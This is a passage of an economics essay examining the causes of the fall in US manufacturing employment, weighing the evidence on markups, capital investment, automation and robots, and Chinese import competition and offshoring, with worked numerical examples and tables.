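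Plants with low labour shares had unusually high value added per worker, not unusually low wages, partly because they charged more than their competitors for similar products. Their prices also tended to rise as their value added rose. Cost-cutting technology should push prices down, so Kehrig and Vincent attribute an important role to demand, for example when a brand becomes fashionable or a new product sells well. These plants also spent more on advertising.

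A typical plant with a labour share in the bottom fifth of its industry had a nearly 60 per cent chance of leaving that group within five years. This is hard to explain if automation was the main cause of low labour shares, since a plant that has replaced its workers with machines would normally keep the machines.

The price evidence is less conclusive. It covers only products for which the census records physical quantities, and a higher price may reflect a better product that new equipment made possible. But if Kehrig and Vincent are broadly right, much of the rise in dollar output per factory worker came from successful products at a minority of plants, which changed over time, and little of it came from more machinery per worker.

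High prices also complicate growth accounting. BLS sets total costs equal to the value of output, apart from some taxes, so the extra profit from a popular product counts as income from capital. Measured against value added, a fall in labour's share from 61 to 41 per cent raises capital's weight from 0.39 to 0.59. If capital per hour grows by 3 per cent a year, its estimated contribution to growth rises from 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points a year, even though the machines are no more useful.

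### Capital and the shift of jobs to services

Two theories explain how capital could move jobs from factories to services even if technology improved equally fast in both.

Daron Acemoglu and Veronica Guerrieri proposed in 2008 that workers move between sectors because some sectors rely more on capital than others. As a country accumulates capital, output per worker grows faster in the sector that relies on it more, and that sector's products become cheaper. If the lower prices raise sales only a little, workers move to the other sector, much as they do in Baumol's account.

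The effect is modest for plausible numbers. If capital's share is 0.5 in factories and 0.3 in services, doubling capital per worker in both raises output per worker by 41 per cent in factories and 23 per cent in services, a relative gain of about 15 per cent for factories. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 between goods and services, factory employment then falls by about 5 per cent relative to service employment. Seventy years of 3 per cent annual growth in capital per worker would reduce manufacturing's share of employment from 31 to about 28 per cent.

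Even this example overstates the effect. Capital's share of manufacturing value added was 39 per cent in 1967, not far above the usual estimates of about a third for the whole economy. The difference grew later, but partly because of high prices, which are not part of the theory.

Francisco Alvarez-Cuadrado, Ngo Van Long and Markus Poschke argued in 2017 that sectors also differ in how easily they can replace labour with capital. When wages double relative to the cost of capital, a factory sector with a capital–labour elasticity of 0.7 increases its capital per worker by 62 per cent, while a service sector with an elasticity of 0.3 increases its by 23 per cent. Factories can then make the same quantity of goods with fewer workers, and services hire the workers who leave, even if customers don't change what they buy.

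This theory fits the faster growth of capital per hour in factories. In its purest form, however, it implies that the flexible sector's share of the country's capital rises while its share of workers falls. American manufacturing's capital grew more slowly than that of private business from 1990 to 2019, so its share of capital fell along with its share of labour. That looks more like relative decline than the replacement of workers with machines. The theory allows for this outcome if other forces are stronger, but those forces would then explain most of the fall in manufacturing's share of workers.

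Another difficulty is that with an elasticity of 0.7, labour's share in factories should have risen as wages went up, but it fell. The theory can explain the fall only if labour-saving technology or rising profits also contributed.

### The investment slowdown

Gordon and Ryu calculate that manufacturers' real investment grew by 5.0 per cent a year between 1987 and 2005 but by 1.0 per cent between 2005 and 2023. Output growth, measured with their corrected prices, slowed by less, from 4.1 to 1.3 per cent a year.

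Factories can keep adding capital even when investment grows slowly. A plant with 100 machines that buys 10 and scraps 8 every year adds two machines a year, even though its purchases never increase. The BLS figures show roughly this pattern after 2007, with capital growing by a little under 2 per cent a year.

Gordon and Ryu place much of the blame on imports, which reduced profits and left existing plants with spare capacity. They also cite research that attributes 80 per cent of the decline in American investment after 2000 to companies buying back their own shares. But companies may have returned this money to shareholders because they had no promising factories to build.

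Some of the investment was never likely to raise output. Between 2010 and 2023, investment in the food industry grew by 3.2 per cent a year and output by 0.2 per cent. Gordon and Ryu think this is consistent with food manufacturers spending money to comply with new safety rules.

Robert Atkinson of ITIF has raised another possibility, that American factories can hire people so cheaply that they have little reason to buy machines. The economics writer Noah Smith discusses this idea in an essay republished by Asia Times. He also cites the economist Chad Syverson, who finds no short-run relationship between increases in capital per worker and labour productivity. Smith replies that companies may need years to learn how to use new equipment. That is reasonable, but manufacturing productivity has now been weak for well over a decade.

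Growth in manufacturers' capital fell by more than half just as job losses peaked. This weak investment is evidence against the idea that accelerating automation removed the factory jobs. If manufacturers had been replacing people with machines at a growing rate after 2000, they should have been buying more machines, unless the machines were very cheap.

The best reply is that automation need not be expensive. Robots are such a small part of equipment spending that robot purchases could double without changing the total much, and software can automate a machine that a factory already owns. Cheap automation should raise measured TFP, which did grow quickly in 2000–07. Automation may therefore have accelerated in those years, although computers and plant closures also raised measured TFP.

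This reply does not hold after 2007. TFP fell, capital grew slowly, and output per unit of capital declined by 2 per cent a year until 2019. Individual factories may well have automated a great deal, but faster automation across manufacturing should have raised at least one of these figures.

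## Automation as machines taking over tasks

Statistics on capital and productivity do not show which tasks machines took over from people. Economists have tried to measure automation more directly, either by inferring it from the share of each industry's income that goes to workers or by counting industrial robots.

### Production as a range of tasks

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) divide production into tasks, each of which can be done by either people or machines. Making shirts, for example, involves designing them, spinning yarn, weaving and dyeing cloth, and also accounting, marketing and transport. Economists usually model new technology differently, as something that makes workers or machines more productive at what they already do.

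The model orders tasks from those where machines have the greatest advantage over people to those where people have the greatest advantage over machines. Machines do every task up to a certain point, and people do the rest. A new automation technology moves that point further along. New work for people, such as computerised design in the textile industry, adds tasks at the far end.

Suppose making shirts takes ten tasks, and each accounts for a tenth of value added whether a person or a machine does it. Machines do four of them and people do six, so labour's share of value added is 60 per cent. If machines take over one more task, labour's share falls to 50 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. If a new task for people then replaces one of the machine tasks, labour's share returns to 60 per cent. They call this the reinstatement effect.

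What employers spend on labour depends on output as well:

total pay = value added × labour's share

If value added is $1 million, the fall in labour's share from 60 to 50 per cent cuts total pay from $600,000 to $500,000. But automation also lowers costs, which lets the industry sell more and creates extra work in the five tasks that people still do. Value added would have to rise by 20 per cent for this "productivity effect" to bring total pay back to $600,000. In this model, automation always lowers labour's share but can raise or lower total pay, while new tasks raise both labour's share and total pay. The model does not determine how a change in total pay divides between jobs and wages.

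A better machine for a task that machines already do, such as a faster automatic loom, has no displacement effect. It raises output and so tends to increase the demand for labour.

### Machines that barely beat the worker

In this model, machines harm workers most when they are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace. Suppose a furniture factory has 100 workers, each costing $50,000 a year, and total costs of $10 million. Twenty of the workers pack furniture, and the factory can replace them with machines. Its prices follow its costs, and when prices fall by 1 per cent, sales rise by about 2 per cent.

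| | Before | Expensive machines | Cheap machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of one packer's work | $50,000 | $49,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of making the original output | $10 million | $9.98 million | $9.2 million |
| Output (before = 100) | 100 | 100.4 | 118 |
| Workers | 100 | 80 | 95 |

Either type of machine replaces the same 20 packers. The expensive machines reduce costs by only 0.2 per cent, so output hardly grows and the factory loses nearly 20 jobs overall. The cheap machines reduce costs by 8 per cent, and the extra sales create about 15 jobs elsewhere in the factory. If sales responded more strongly to prices, the factory could end up with more workers than before.

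Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that replace workers but raise productivity only slightly. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced staff but is poor in most people's opinion. They suggest that such technologies help explain why American productivity growth was disappointing after 1987 even though, by their estimates, automation accelerated.

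That explanation works better for total factor productivity (TFP) than for labour productivity. In the example, output per worker rises by 25 per cent with either machine, because 80 people now produce what 100 did. An expensive machine can therefore raise output per worker while leaving costs and TFP almost unchanged. Official output per hour in factories fell slightly between 2010 and 2023, so widespread so-so automation fits those years only if something else was reducing productivity at the same time.

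### Estimates from labour's share of income

No survey lists all the tasks in the American economy, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer changes in tasks from labour's share of value added in each industry. They first estimate how much that share should have changed because of wages and the cost of capital, and attribute the rest to tasks:

change due to tasks = percentage change in labour's share − change due to wages and the cost of capital

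They assume a capital–labour elasticity of substitution of 0.8, so labour's share rises slightly when labour becomes more expensive relative to capital. If labour's share starts at 60 per cent and wages, after allowing for productivity, rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital, the share should increase by about 0.8 per cent. If it falls by 5 per cent instead, the change due to tasks is about −5.8 per cent.

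Acemoglu and Restrepo average these changes over five-year periods. They count an industry's average change as displacement if it is negative and as reinstatement if it is positive. If an industry automates some tasks and creates others within the same five years, the method captures only the difference, so it may understate both effects.

The table shows their results for the private economy, as contributions to the growth of total pay per head of population.

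| Per cent a year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Productivity effect (growth of GDP per head) | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Growth of total pay per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |

Before 1987, displacement and reinstatement cancelled out in both manufacturing and the whole economy. By these estimates, factories automated a good deal of work in the decades when they were still adding jobs, but new tasks made up for it. After 1987, displacement in manufacturing rose to about 1.1 per cent a year, or roughly 30 per cent in total.

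That total is close to the fall in the number of factory jobs since 1990, but it measures displacement in terms of total pay, which also depends on wages, and it leaves out the demand for labour that new tasks and higher output created. Across the whole economy, slower productivity growth accounts for nearly three quarters of the slowdown in pay after 1987, and the changes in tasks account for most of the rest.

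Acemoglu and Restrepo think displacement accelerated mainly because incentives changed. The American tax system subsidises equipment, for example through tax credits, and taxes employment through payroll taxes, so a machine that costs slightly more than a worker before tax may be cheaper after tax. They also think new technology may have made automation easier, or ideas for new tasks may have run out.

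### What else lowers labour's share

The method attributes to automation any fall in labour's share that wages and the cost of capital do not explain. Suppose a factory pays its workers $60 out of value added of $100. Its product becomes fashionable, and it raises its prices until value added is $120, while still paying its workers $60. Labour's share falls from 60 to 50 per cent, and the method records displacement of about 17 per cent, although every worker still does the same tasks.

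Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that changes in the markup of prices over costs could distort their results. Kehrig and Vincent found evidence of high prices at plants with low labour shares, which suggests that this is a serious problem in manufacturing. Automation therefore probably does not account for all of the 1.1 per cent a year.

Offshoring causes a similar difficulty, because a company that moves sewing to Mexico takes tasks away from its American workers just as it would if it bought a sewing robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that industries that offshored more saw larger shifts away from labour. They find no such association for imports of finished goods from China, as their model predicts, because a factory that loses customers to imports need not change how it divides tasks between workers and machines.

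They also test whether the estimates match direct evidence of automation. The shift away from labour between 1987 and 2017 was larger in industries that adopted more robots and in those that started with more routine jobs. Within manufacturing, it was larger in industries where more firms used technologies such as computer-controlled machinery in 1988–93. These relationships hold after adjusting for offshoring and Chinese imports.

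Each measure alone explains less than a fifth of the differences between industries. Other causes could explain much of the rest, but a low figure is expected because each measure covers only part of automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo also argue that technologies that only make workers or machines better at their existing tasks could not explain the changes in labour's share, because changes of that size would have required productivity gains several times larger than those recorded in the past seventy years.

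### Robots and local employment

Researchers can count robots instead of inferring automation from income. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, collects sales figures from robot suppliers. Under its definition, an industrial robot runs automatically and can be reprogrammed for different tasks, such as welding, painting or packing, so looms and cranes do not count.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, used these figures to compare 722 American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. There are no counts of robots for each zone, so they calculated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries. If 10 per cent of a zone's workers were in an industry that added 50 robots per thousand workers, and the rest were in industries that added none, the zone's exposure was 5 robots per thousand workers.

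A simple comparison could be misleading because a local recession might affect both employment and the decision to buy robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used robot adoption in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States. A local recession in the United States would have little effect on robot purchases in those countries, so adoption there is a better guide to improvements in the technology. They also used each zone's mix of industries in 1970, well before robots became common.

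Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent, relative to other zones. The fall in employment is equivalent to about six jobs for each robot, including jobs in shops and construction that disappeared because local people had less to spend.

The national effect should be smaller than the local effect, because robots also make goods cheaper for people in other places and raise the income of the owners of the companies that use them. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 per cent. The number of robots rose by about one per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, which implies a total loss of about 400,000 jobs. This figure depends on several assumptions,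 including that robots reduce costs by 30 per cent and that each does the work of three people.

Most of these jobs were probably outside manufacturing. In the local results, factories accounted for a little over a third of the fall in employment. If the same was true nationally, robots removed about 140,000 factory jobs, compared with a total loss of nearly four million between 1990 and 2007. Even the larger local estimate of six jobs per robot would imply that robots removed only about 270,000 factory jobs.

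The evidence that robots reduced local employment is fairly strong. Commuting zones with high exposure to robots did not lose jobs faster than others between 1970 and 1990, and the results hold after adjusting for Chinese imports, which had an effect about 2.5 times as large as that of robots. Zones whose industries invested more in capital or computers generally did not lose jobs, which supports distinguishing automation from capital deepening.

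The main weakness is that the results rely heavily on one industry. Carmakers had 38 per cent of all robots, and the car industry's share of local employment explains two thirds of the differences in exposure between zones. Other problems in car-making towns could therefore be mistaken for effects of robots. But when Acemoglu and Restrepo measured exposure separately for cars and for other industries, the estimated losses were similar, at 0.46 and 0.37 points. The effect was smaller over the longer period of 1990–2014, at 0.25 points, perhaps because some jobs returned as wages adjusted.

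### Robots and output

The automation argument holds up well in industries that used many robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that, across 19 American industries, those adopting more robots had faster growth in value added and labour productivity but weaker employment growth. Manufacturing industries added an average of seven robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. An increase of that size was associated with a fall of about 6 per cent in total pay relative to industries without robots.

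The industries that installed many robots were mostly not those where imports rose fastest. Makers of cars, plastics, chemicals and metal products installed many, and their value added grew by 2 to 4 per cent a year between 1992 and 2007. Textile mills and printers installed few, and their value added shrank. Robots therefore cannot explain the collapse of employment in textiles.

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. As Gordon and Ryu report, they found that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 5 per cent over the whole period. They found no significant fall in total employment, but low-skilled workers fared worse. The difference from the American results may be real, since a robot's effect depends on wages and on how much more customers buy when prices fall. The two studies also measure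 different things, because a comparison of industries does not capture the business that local shops and builders lose when a factory cuts jobs.

### Growing firms in shrinking industries

Firm-level studies often find that firms that buy robots hire more people. Using German administrative data, Benmelech and Zator found in *Robots and Firm Investment* (2023) that firms increased employment after investing in robots. But total employment fell modestly in the industries and regions most exposed to robots.

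These results are compatible if firms with robots take sales from firms without them. Suppose two companies each make 1,000 doors a month with 100 workers. One buys robots and can now make 1,000 doors with 70 workers. It cuts its prices and sells more doors, partly to new customers but mainly to people who used to buy from its rival.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Company with robots: doors sold | 1,000 | 1,500 |
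| Company with robots: workers | 100 | 105 |
| Rival: doors sold | 1,000 | 600 |
| Rival: workers | 100 | 60 |
| Both companies: workers | 200 | 165 |

Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found that French manufacturers with robots grew while their competitors and the industry as a whole lost jobs. Comparing firms with and without robots can therefore give a misleading picture of employment in the industry. Suppose two companies each have 100 workers, and the one with robots adds 5 while its rival cuts 40. An economist who compared the two might conclude that robots were very good for employment, although the industry lost 35 jobs.

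The effect on American employment depends on where the rival is. The United States loses 35 jobs if the rival is in Ohio but gains five if it is abroad. A company without robots might also have lost sales to a foreign competitor that had them. National employment statistics do not separate jobs lost to robots from jobs that would have gone abroad anyway.

Firms that buy robots also differ from other firms before they buy them. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* finds that large plants, exporters and plants with many low-skilled workers were more likely to go on to adopt robots, as the economists Koch, Manuylov and Smolka had found in other research. A successful exporter might have hired more people even without robots, and a company that wins a large order may both buy robots and hire staff to fill it.

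Benmelech and Zator find that firms tend to invest in robots when they have trouble hiring. A robot that fills a vacancy does not put anyone out of a job, and it may let the firm accept orders that create work for others. In the task model, scarce labour also makes automation more productive. If packers in the furniture factory cost $80,000 a year instead of $50,000, even the $49,000 machine would save a lot of money. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this is why automation seems to have had better effects on employment in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing quickly, than in the United States.

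American manufacturers also report worker shortages, with more than 400,000 unfilled jobs in the third quarter of 2025. Gordon and Ryu think a lack of skilled workers may be holding back the adoption of robots, because factories need technicians to run and maintain them. Technician jobs are examples of reinstatement, but they do little for a former assembler who lacks the training.

Evidence from American plants is consistent with the German results. Equitable Growth's *Recent working paper explores connection between capital investment and labor demand* describes research on plants that received tax breaks for investment. These plants hired more workers because they expanded production, and the increase was larger at plants that also used more robots. Average earnings fell, apparently because the plants hired more people from groups that tend to earn less. The research covers investment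 in general, so it does not show that robots caused the hiring.

### The number of robots

Robots have spread quickly from a low starting point. The United States had 35 robots per 10,000 industrial workers in 1993, 149 in 2014 and 255 in 2020, according to Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2026). A slightly different series that covers only manufacturing rises from 176 in 2015 to 307 in 2024, or about one robot for every 33 factory workers. China's figure rose from 51 to 567 over the same nine years.

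The increase in robots per American factory worker since 2015 amounts to about 165,000 robots, given a factory workforce of roughly 12.5 million. If each still removed 3.3 jobs, a little over a third of them in factories, factories would have lost around 190,000 jobs in nine years, or 1.5 per cent of their employment. But they employed more people at the end of that period than at the beginning.

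The increase in robots was also smaller than some people expected. In 2015 the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, published two scenarios for robot adoption over the next decade. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that the more cautious one implied about three more robots per thousand American workers by 2025. The actual increase by 2024 was about half that.

Robots made up 1.1 per cent of American manufacturers' equipment spending in 2021. Across whole economies, the share is less than 0.3 per cent, according to Benmelech and Zator, who also find that robots are spreading more slowly than information technology did. These percentages may understate the full cost of using robots. A robot typically costs between $44,000 and $88,000, but installing, programming and maintaining it makes up at least two thirds of the total cost. If the 1.1 per cent covers only the machines, the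 full cost might be three or four times as high, which would still be a small part of manufacturers' investment.

The carmakers that installed the most robots have not become noticeably more productive. Gordon and Ryu note that over two decades the leading car plants mainly automated their simplest and most repetitive work, in body and paint shops. Once those shops were full of robots, adding more may have brought smaller gains.

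### Automation before and beyond robots

Robots are only one kind of automation, so studies that measure automation by counting robots miss the rest. Numerically controlled machine tools, which follow a program instead of a machinist's hand, reached American factories in the 1950s, long before robots were common. Software has since taken over many clerical tasks that manufacturers also employ people to do, such as parts of accounting and stock control. By the late 1980s, official surveys of manufacturers covered programmable controllers, automatic storage systems, driverless vehicles and sensors on machinery, all of which can take over tasks without necessarily counting as robots.

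The small number of jobs lost to robots is therefore probably a lower limit on the number lost to automation. The estimates based on labour's share are probably too high for manufacturing because they include some effects of offshoring and high prices. The gap between the two is wide, and much of it concerns ordinary machinery and software that no one has counted as carefully as robots.

German data suggest that these other technologies affect employment differently. In *Digitization and Automation*, Zator studied firms' investment in a wide range of digital and automated equipment. Labour shortages encouraged this investment too. The investment typically reduced employment in manufacturing, but tended to go with more hiring in finance and information technology.

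## Import competition, offshoring and outsourcing

Factory workers can lose work to other people as well as to machines. A foreign company may win their employer's customers, or the employer may move some production abroad or pay another American company to do it. These changes have different effects on jobs, value added and measured productivity, although people often call all of them offshoring.

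Suppose an American bicycle factory has 100 workers. It sells $20 million of bicycles a year and spends $8 million on materials, parts and services, so its value added is $12 million. The table shows what could happen next. Under import competition, a foreign bicycle maker takes a quarter of the factory's sales, and the factory cuts its purchases and workforce by a quarter. Under offshoring, the company closes its frame shop, which has 30 workers, and imports finished frames, which adds $3 million to its spending on parts. Under outsourcing, it dismisses 20 packers and cleaners and pays an American staffing agency $1 million to supply 20 people for the same work.

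| | Before | Import competition | Offshoring | Outsourcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $20m | $15m | $20m | $20m |
| Purchases | $8m | $6m | $11m | $9m |
| Value added | $12m | $9m | $9m | $11m |
| Factory's own workers | 100 | 75 | 70 | 80 |
| Value added per worker | $120,000 | $120,000 | $128,600 | $137,500 |
| American jobs, including agency staff | 100 | 75 | 70 | 100 |

Import competition, offshoring and outsourcing can all raise measured productivity without new machinery. Import competition leaves this factory's productivity unchanged, but it can raise the industry's average if less productive factories close. Offshoring raises the factory's value added per worker by 7 per cent because the frame shop produced less value per worker than the rest of the factory, though offshoring bias in the price data can exaggerate the gain. Outsourcing raises it by 15 per cent, even though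 100 people still do the same work, and shifts 20 jobs from manufacturing to services in the statistics.

Import totals include both foreign rivals' products and the parts and goods that American companies order from abroad, so most studies estimate the combined effect of import competition and offshoring.

### Rising imports and falling output

Import penetration is imports divided by the sum of imports and domestic production. Gordon and Ryu calculate that its average across 19 manufacturing industries rose from 13 per cent in 1988 to 28 per cent in 2018. In 2018 it was 97 per cent in clothing and 84 per cent in computers and electronics, but only 5 per cent in petroleum products. China supplied slightly more than half of the growth in imports relative to American manufacturing output between 2000 and 2010. Imports from China have since fallen a little on this measure, and Mexico has become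 the largest supplier.

Output tended to grow more slowly in industries where imports gained more. Across the 18 industries other than computers, Gordon and Ryu find a correlation of −0.69 between the rise in import penetration from 1989 to 2005 and output growth from 2000 to 2010. Differences in the rise in import penetration therefore account statistically for about half of the variation in output growth. Output fell by 71 per cent in clothing, 38 per cent in furniture and 33 per cent in electrical equipment and appliances.

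Part of the correlation may be circular, however, because import penetration is calculated partly from domestic production. If Americans import $20 million worth of lamps and make $80 million worth, import penetration is 20 per cent. If domestic production falls to $60 million for some unrelated reason, import penetration rises to 25 per cent without any increase in imports. The two periods overlap between 2000 and 2005, so falling output could have raised import penetration, just as rising import penetration could have reduced output.

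Gordon and Ryu also point out that petroleum products had the lowest import penetration of any industry, yet their productivity growth fell by 6 percentage points a year after 2005, a larger drop than in clothing. Imports therefore cannot fully explain why manufacturing productivity slowed, though they may still have reduced output and jobs in the industries that faced them.

### Chinese imports and local jobs

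Economists have tried to isolate the effect of imports by comparing places. Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared 722 US commuting zones in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They measured each zone's exposure by the growth of Chinese imports in the industries where its people worked. A town that made toys or furniture could be far more exposed than a town with just as many factory workers in other industries.

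American imports of Chinese furniture might also grow because Americans were buying more furniture overall, which would help American factories too. Autor and his co-authors therefore predicted American imports from the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo later used European data on robots.

They found that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age adults with a factory job by about 0.6 percentage points. To turn this into a national figure, they used the following calculation:

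jobs lost = effect per $1,000 × growth in imports per worker × share due to Chinese supply × working-age population

Between 2000 and 2007, US imports from China grew by about $1,840 per worker, and the US working-age population averaged 186.5 million. Autor and colleagues attributed 48 per cent of the import growth to changes in China and left out the rest, which may have come from American demand. That gives a loss of about 982,000 factory jobs (0.596 per cent × 1.84 × 0.48 × 186.5 million). The same method gives a loss of 548,000 jobs for the 1990s, and 1.53 million for 1990 to 2007. Counting all of the import growth would raise the 1990 to 2007 total to about 3.2 million.

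There is good evidence that imports caused the local losses. The zones that later faced the most Chinese competition had not been losing factory jobs much faster than others in the 1970s and 1980s. The link between imports and job losses also hardly changes after adjusting for the share of routine jobs in each zone, a rough measure of how easily computers could replace its workers. Zones with more routine jobs also lost more factory jobs, so imports and automation both seem to have contributed.

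Few people moved away from the affected zones, and other local employers did not hire more, so the number of people who were unemployed or had stopped looking for work rose by roughly the number of factory jobs lost. About a tenth of those who lost their jobs later received federal disability benefits.

These estimates leave out imports from countries other than China. Autor and colleagues could not reliably measure the separate effect of Mexican and Central American imports, because the zones most exposed to them were largely the ones most exposed to Chinese imports.

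### From local comparisons to a national total

A local comparison measures how much worse exposed places did than other places, not how many jobs the country lost. If factory employment falls by 10 per cent in towns that compete with China and by 4 per cent in towns that do not, only 6 percentage points of the decline in the exposed towns is attributed to imports, and the other 4 to something else.

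But imports may also have affected the second group of towns. If their factories supplied parts to the first group, imports may have caused some of the 4 per cent fall, which would make the national loss larger than the comparison implies. If they gained orders from China, their employment would have fallen by more than 4 per cent without that trade, and the national loss is smaller than the comparison implies. The difference between the two groups is 6 points in every case, so it cannot be used on its own to calculate the national loss. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem, which *General Equilibrium Effects in Space* attributes to connections between regions.

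Autor and colleagues acknowledge that their national figure assumes Chinese imports reduced the total number of factory jobs rather than just moving them between regions. If trade had been balanced, growing exports might have created as many jobs in some regions as imports removed in others. They consider a national loss plausible because the United States ran a large trade deficit and its imports from China grew far more than its exports there.

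*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) compares national industries instead of places. It estimates that Chinese imports directly removed 560,000 manufacturing jobs between 1999 and 2011. Including the effect on suppliers raises the estimate to 985,000 jobs in manufacturing and 1.98 million in the whole economy. Steel mills, for example, lose business when appliance factories close, and iron-ore mines, which sell 83 per cent of their output to manufacturers, lose business when steel mills shrink.

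Acemoglu and colleagues also compare commuting zones over the same years and estimate a loss of 2.4 million jobs across all industries. Their industry estimate leaves out jobs that displaced workers found in growing industries, as well as jobs lost because those workers had less to spend. The local estimate includes both effects within a commuting zone but misses effects on suppliers and customers elsewhere. They regard the industry estimate as a cautious minimum because the local results suggest that lower spending eliminated more jobs than new hiring added. That conclusion is less secure because the local results would also miss hiring in distant cities.

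In *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2018) calculated a national total by simulating the economy. In their model, 38 countries and 50 American states trade with one another across 22 industries, and workers can change industry or state at a cost. They chose the productivity growth in China needed to produce the observed rise in Chinese imports, using the same eight-country method to exclude the effect of American demand. They then reran the model without that growth.

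The two runs differ by 550,000 American manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of them in computers and electronics. Construction and services expand in the model because they can buy cheaper materials, and construction gains about 50,000 jobs. Americans as a whole become 0.2 per cent better off, but the effect ranges from a loss of 0.8 per cent to a gain of 1 per cent, depending on industry and state.

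A simulation gives a national total directly, but the total depends on the model. *The Impact of Trade on Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2015), an earlier version of the same research, put the loss at about 1 million jobs. In *Must-read* (2016), the economist Brad DeLong quoted another version that gave 800,000. Across versions, the estimate for the same historical event fell by nearly half in three years.

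The job totals are also easy to confuse because they cover different periods and parts of the economy. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025) attributes about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 to China, and puts this at 1.5 to 2 million jobs. But a quarter of the 3.4 million factory jobs lost in those years is about 850,000. The range of 1.5 to 2 million resembles the estimates for 1990 to 2007 and for the whole economy.

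### The tariff change of 2000

*The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (Pierce and Schott, 2016) studies a change in American trade policy that left the tariffs importers paid unchanged. Since 1980, American presidents had given China the low tariffs that most trading partners received, but only for a year at a time. If Congress had blocked a renewal, the average tariff on Chinese goods would have jumped from 4 to 37 per cent. The House of Representatives voted on renewal every year from 1990 to 2001, and on average 38 per cent of votes were against. A representative of the toymaker Mattel told Congress that the risk might be small but the result would be catastrophic, because the tariff on toys would rise to 70 per cent.

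In October 2000 Congress voted to make the low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent, and the change took effect when China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001. Companies could now invest in Chinese production without worrying that the next vote would raise tariffs. The change mattered most in industries whose tariffs could have risen furthest, so Pierce and Schott compared employment before and after 2000 in industries with large and small potential increases. These potential increases varied mainly because of tariffs Congress had set in 1930, which could not have been a response to recent job losses.

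An industry in which tariffs on Chinese goods could have risen by 40 percentage points lost about 8 per cent more of its employment than one in which they could have risen by 23 points. This relationship did not exist before 2001, or in the European Union, which had given China permanent low tariffs in 1980. The European result makes it unlikely that the affected industries were simply declining everywhere.

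On average, employment fell by about 14 per cent relative to a hypothetical industry with no tariff risk. The comparison again leaves out any effect common to all industries, so the figure is not an estimate of the total loss, which Pierce and Schott say their method cannot provide.

### Companies that moved production abroad

Pierce and Schott's evidence suggests that American companies themselves moved some of the work to China. A commission that Congress set up to track the effects of the tariff change counted more than 80 companies that announced such moves between October 2000 and April 2001, with announcements rising from two a month to nineteen. In the industries most affected, the number of American importers grew, as did Chinese exports by foreign-owned companies and the number of firms trading with related companies across the border. These changes are consistent with multinationals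 replacing American production with production in their own Chinese plants.

The jobs might not have survived even if these companies had stayed. A furniture maker that kept its American plant might have lost its customers to a competitor that had moved abroad. Offshoring and import competition eliminate jobs in different ways, but a company may offshore because it expects to lose sales to imports.

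Some industries moved abroad mainly for reasons other than cheap labour. According to research cited by Gordon and Ryu, labour accounts for only about 5 per cent of the cost of making computer hardware. They attribute the industry's move to Asia largely to better production engineering there, government subsidies, worker training and closeness to other suppliers. Automating American factories would not necessarily have kept the work in such an industry at home, since there was little labour cost to save.

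Trade can also affect automation. Pierce and Schott find that American plants which survived the tariff change began to use more capital per worker. They may have switched to products that need less labour, or bought labour-saving machines to compete. If they automated, trade indirectly caused some of the job losses from automation. Fort, Pierce and Schott (2018), in *New Perspectives on the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, find evidence in data on individual plants that both trade and technology contributed to the decline, and warn that the total effect of either is difficult to estimate.

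Offshoring can also discourage automation, since a company that can have its shirts sewn cheaply in China has little reason to develop a sewing robot. Gordon and Ryu cite a study by Bena and Simintzi, which found that after a 1999 trade agreement between the United States and China, companies able to offshore were less willing to develop labour-saving methods for their existing products.

### Exports and cheaper parts

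Trade with China also created jobs. Some research finds that China bought more American goods as it grew richer. But *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and British exports to China did not grow enough to offset the sharp rise in imports. Germany and Switzerland sold much more to China and lost fewer factory jobs. Exports can therefore protect manufacturing jobs, but they probably protected few in the United States.

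Cheaper parts can also create jobs. If the bicycle factory's imported frames let it cut prices and sell 10 per cent more bicycles, it would hire about seven more people. It would have to sell 43 per cent more to get back to 100 workers. As with robots, any sales it took from other American factories would reduce employment there.

The evidence that cheaper parts helped American factories is weak. Acemoglu and colleagues found no clear effect on industries whose suppliers faced Chinese competition. Other research has found that imported parts and materials added jobs in Germany and Japan, but not in the United States.

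The benefits of trade with China seem to have gone mainly to parts of the economy outside manufacturing. In *To Find Relative Earnings Gains After the China Shock, Look Upstream* (2026), Pierce, Schott and Tello-Trillo find that American workers outside manufacturing earned more, relative to others, when Chinese competition increased among their employers' suppliers. The gains were smaller for people with low initial earnings or little time at their firm, and factory workers had no such gains. This is good evidence that the trade had benefits, but it does not contradict the estimates of factory jobs lost.

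### Factories that became offices and warehouses

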